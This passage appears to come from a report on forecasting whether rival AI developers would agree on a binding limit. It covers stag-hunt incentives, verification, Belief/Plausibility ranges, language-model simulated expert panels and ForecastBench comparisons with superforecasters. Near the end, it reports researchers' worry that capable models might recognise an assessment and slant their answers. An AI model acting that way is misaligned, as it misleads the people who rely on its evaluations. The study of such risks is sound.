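A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one will occur. In the example at the start of this section, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, a developer should keep the limit only if it is at least 66% confident that its rival will too. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the required confidence rises to 90%, and at 50% it falls to 36%. Experts could estimate how confident each developer actually is, but this is separate from estimating the payoffs because it depends on how much the developers trust each other.

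Developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and its rival puts it at 30%. The first gains by racing, and the second, if it realises this, will race as well. But a model that used their average belief of 20%, which is above the 17% threshold, would wrongly predict that both could keep the limit. Near such a threshold, changing the weights on experts can also change the model's result. The relevant beliefs are those of the people who decide, and a 30% estimate from a panel of AI researchers doesn't show that a chief executive or a president agrees.

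Domestic politics is another obstacle. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party also wants to win the next election, which may favour short-term decisions that harm the country in the long run. Similarly, a chief executive who privately prefers a limit may face investors who want the next model on time.

Even developers willing to cooperate need a way to check on each other. In all of Abraham and colleagues' games, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to, so being able to prove restraint can sustain an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries, suggests that checking may work only for a while. It examines a 36-month pause that the leading country enforces by threatening to restart. If racing from the beginning has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the threat is not believable at first, because the leader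 would rather let its rival cheat. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable, and an agreement can hold until about month ten. If racing has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth less to both sides. It then lasts only a few days at the assumed cost of monitoring, or about five months at half that cost.

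A planner needs two further estimates to turn a model into a forecast. Suppose experts estimate a 60% chance that at least two leading developers will think a binding limit is in their interest during 2027. The experts put the chance that those developers bring a limit into force that year at 20% if they do think so, and 1% if they don't. The forecast is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 12%. Halving the 20% lowers the forecast to about 6%, while raising the 60% to 80% increases it only to about 16%. Models can help estimate the 60%, but the 20% depends on trust, politics and verification, and still has to come from judgement.

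### Ranges instead of single probabilities

When many inputs are uncertain, a single probability may suggest that experts know more than they do. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for and against an event. The strength of the evidence for the event is called Belief, and one minus the strength of the evidence against it is called Plausibility.

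Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because every side except the two known to be blank could have a star. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides already seen.

Two experts could both give a binding limit a 10% chance but have different amounts of evidence. One has evidence in favour worth 5% (the Belief) and evidence against worth 45%, so the Plausibility is 55%. The other has a Belief of 0.5% and evidence against worth 4.5%, so the Plausibility is 95.5%. Lohn calculates probability as the evidence in favour divided by all the evidence, which gives 10% in both cases. But the second expert has far less evidence, so a planner should expect that forecast to change more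 when new evidence arrives. Lohn suggests such differences might explain some of the disagreement about AI catastrophe. Two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could in principle have the same evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain that an event will happen. If they say the remaining 85% and 80% reflect what they don't know, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they instead count the remainder as evidence against the event, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Organisers would therefore have to ask experts explicitly how much they don't know, and justify their choice of rule.

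Lohn advises policymakers to ask experts for Belief and Plausibility, although he admits that combination rules can produce strange results and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. Decisions usually require comparing two numbers, such as a risk estimate and a limit. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes that independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and that the government take a weighted average and enforce a cap, perhaps 1% a month. Suppose the assessors report a Belief of 0.2% and a Plausibility of 5%. Comparing the cap with either figure means going back to a single number. A law that uses Plausibility could stop a company merely because nobody has studied its models, while a law that uses Belief could let the company carry on for the same reason.

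The ministry that would train inspectors at a probability of 20% has the same problem, since 20% lies inside both experts' ranges. Their probability of 10% is below its threshold, so it would wait. It can use the ranges to decide how soon to ask them again and whether to pay for research in the meantime.

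## Language models as substitutes for expert panels

Asking human experts again whenever the evidence changes is slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Good panellists are also hard to recruit, as the researchers who built the ransomware model found. If a congressional committee took up antitrust protection for AI developers, a human panel's forecast of a binding limit could be out of date for months. Language models can answer the same afternoon, so several research groups have tried using them in place of experts.

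### A simulated panel, step by step

Lorenz and Fritz use language models for both the experts and the facilitator. People only write the question and collect the evidence.

1. The organisers write a persona for each simulated expert, which is a short description of a job, a background and a way of reasoning. For questions about cyberattacks there were five, including a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
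2. Each simulated expert gets the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, without seeing the other answers.
3. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures, without attributing them to anyone.
4. Each simulated expert reads the summary and gives a revised estimate.
5. A formula combines the final estimates. Lorenz and Fritz used the mean for most single numbers, the median for skewed ones, and an equally weighted linear pool when the experts gave percentiles.

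For the question about the binding limit, the personas might include an antitrust lawyer and a former congressional aide, and the evidence would include the White House accord and the resolution criteria.

To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results. Panels running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points. But this test used a single round, so it can't show whether the feedback and revision helped. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

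Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to develop working malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. The panel simulated by GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5 points, and Claude's by 12.8. This shows that simulated experts can resemble real ones, but nobody knows which panel was right.

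The models resembled human experts less on long-range questions. In a study of melting ice sheets, the two models' median forecasts for 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6. They also differed from the experts on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. A first agreement between AI developers has no known baseline either, so a simulated panel's forecast of one deserves similar caution.

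The main attraction of a language model panel is that organisers can rerun it. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the ice-sheet evidence, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. An organiser could likewise add each new bill or accord to the evidence and rerun the panel to see which evidence changed the forecast.

### Rewarding experts who never change their minds

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) built a larger panel in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and parts of it can depend on forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model in an emergency. The researchers divided 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and regulatory analyst, among 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their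 answers fell below ten points.

Each copy's weight was inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its own answers across the rounds. Unlike performance weights, these weights involve no seed questions. Two invented experts, forecasting a binding limit, show the problem:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40% | 41% | 42% | 1 point | 91% |
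| Expert B | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 9% |

Suppose both experts began by counting voluntary pledges as binding limits, and only Expert B gradually noticed the mistake. The weighted average of their final answers is 39%, compared with 26% under equal weights. If no agreement comes into force, the weighted forecast gets a Brier score of 0.15, the equally weighted one 0.07, and Expert B alone 0.01. The weights would have been the same if Expert A had been right all along, because the formula does not take accuracy into account.

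Changing an answer is often a good sign, as it was in the reef study. Under this formula, the participant who corrected 60 starfish to 0.6 in that study would have lost nearly all influence. An expert who gave the same answer every time would have a standard deviation of zero and therefore infinite weight, unless the organisers set a limit. A language model's consistency also depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

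Barrett and colleagues tested their panel on 100 Metaculus questions and found it better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd. They compared the whole procedure with the crowd, so the result doesn't show that the weights helped. The two sets of forecasts differed most on political and organisational questions that depended on shifting alliances and strategic decisions. Questions about an agreement between AI developers fit that description fairly well.

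The panel gave a 67% probability to the claim that developers have incentives not to shut systems down. This is not the probability that a developer would refuse to shut one down, and no outcome could settle whether the claim is true. The panel also gave between 62% and 73% to six of the seven other possible weaknesses it considered in a safety case, so the model may simply have been giving its usual figure for "probably". Ten repeat runs produced similar answers, but the model could have made the same mistake each time.

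### Fifty copies are not fifty experts

Copies of one model tend to make the same errors because they have the same training and, in these panels, the same evidence, whereas human panellists have read different things and worked in different places. Giving the copies different personas changes this only a little. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Near-unanimity in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

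The ransomware study also produced a clear example of a shared error. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Adding more copies would not have corrected this, and using a second company's model did not, since GPT-5.1 and Claude both made the mistake. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the simulated experts' reasons, and clearer wording removed the error.

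The formula used earlier for related questions can also roughly estimate how many independent experts a panel of copies is equivalent to. If the errors of 50 copies have a correlation of 0.8, the panel provides as much information as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent experts. Five different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7. These correlations are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for forecasts of developers' conduct. But an organiser with a fixed budget should probably add different models before adding personas.

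Telling simulated experts to argue doesn't make them independent. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a single model plays five energy experts, with instructions to challenge each other before they agree. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words and let a reader trace every decision, but the same model wrote both sides of every argument. Ross and Ross mention using a different model for each expert as an alternative.

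### How models compare with superforecasters

A single well-built AI system may still forecast as well as a good human panel. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests this with questions from two sources. Half are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and the other half, called market questions, come from public forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

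This came sooner than most forecasters had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in how people read these results. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and largely alone, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute must use a statistical adjustment to compare scores on different questions, and accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment added in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that about eight superforecasters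 answered each question, whereas it normally uses at least 16.

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest.

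ForecastBench's main index gives 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts. Dominus calculated that the benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the market price and 68.1 when they were, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The question about a binding limit has no market price. The best systems search for evidence and should do better than these simple models, but their ForecastBench scores don't show by how much.

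Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem of the old human baseline because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson reports that the team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, before the near-tie that summer. A team of all 274 AI systems was 12 points behind in the summer, much worse than the selected team. Hindustan Times reports that an AI system also won the summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, and that the best systems combine models from different companies.

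The best AI systems are about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary short-term questions. De Neufville (2026) reached a similar view in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, after arguing a year earlier that AI systems couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so there are commercial interests on both sides of this dispute.

### Asking a model about its own maker

Those ordinary questions differ from the one about a binding limit. Metaculus gives two typical examples from its spring tournament: how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. The second concerns an AI developer, but OpenAI could file without any rival's consent.

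Splitting the forecast into parts, such as the chance of an agreement with and without legal cover, may not suit AI systems either. According to Astral Codex Ten, a test about a year earlier found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't fix the underestimation, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences.

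The models also come from the companies whose conduct is being forecast. If an organiser asks GPT whether OpenAI will accept a shared limit, OpenAI's training choices could affect the answer, for example by making the model give too much weight to the company's public promises. Nobody has shown the size or direction of any such bias. Hiding the companies' names could reduce it but would also remove information. In Lorenz and Fritz's accuracy test, the panels' estimates became nearly useless when the researchers withheld the names of the AI systems and benchmarks.

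A better check is to ask models from several developers the same question and see whether each one rates its own maker more favourably than the other models do. Even if none does, they could share a bias in favour of the industry. The models also lack the inside knowledge that makes a company's employees useful panellists.

Participants at the workshop on AI risk modelling that Jackson and colleagues described in September 2026 disagreed about using language models to simulate experts. Some objected that the method is new and has little evidence behind it. Others strongly wanted to find out whether it could replace human panels, because experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues worry that the method is circular, because it uses AI systems to judge the risks of similar systems, and that more capable models might recognise an assessment and slant their answers. They also expect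 policymakers to trust a model less than a human panel, even where the model is more accurate. They favour combining models with human panels, and consider comparing different models a higher priority than comparing prompts.

A panel that combines human experts with copies of a language model needs a rule for weighting the copies. Suppose nine human experts put the chance of a binding limit at 19% on average, and 50 copies of one model put it at 5%. If every answer has equal weight, the combined forecast is about 7%, because the copies have 85% of the weight. If the copies together count as one expert, it is 17.6%. The organiser could produce almost any figure between 5% and 19% by choosing the number of copies, so the report should list human and simulated forecasts separately, with one figure for each model.
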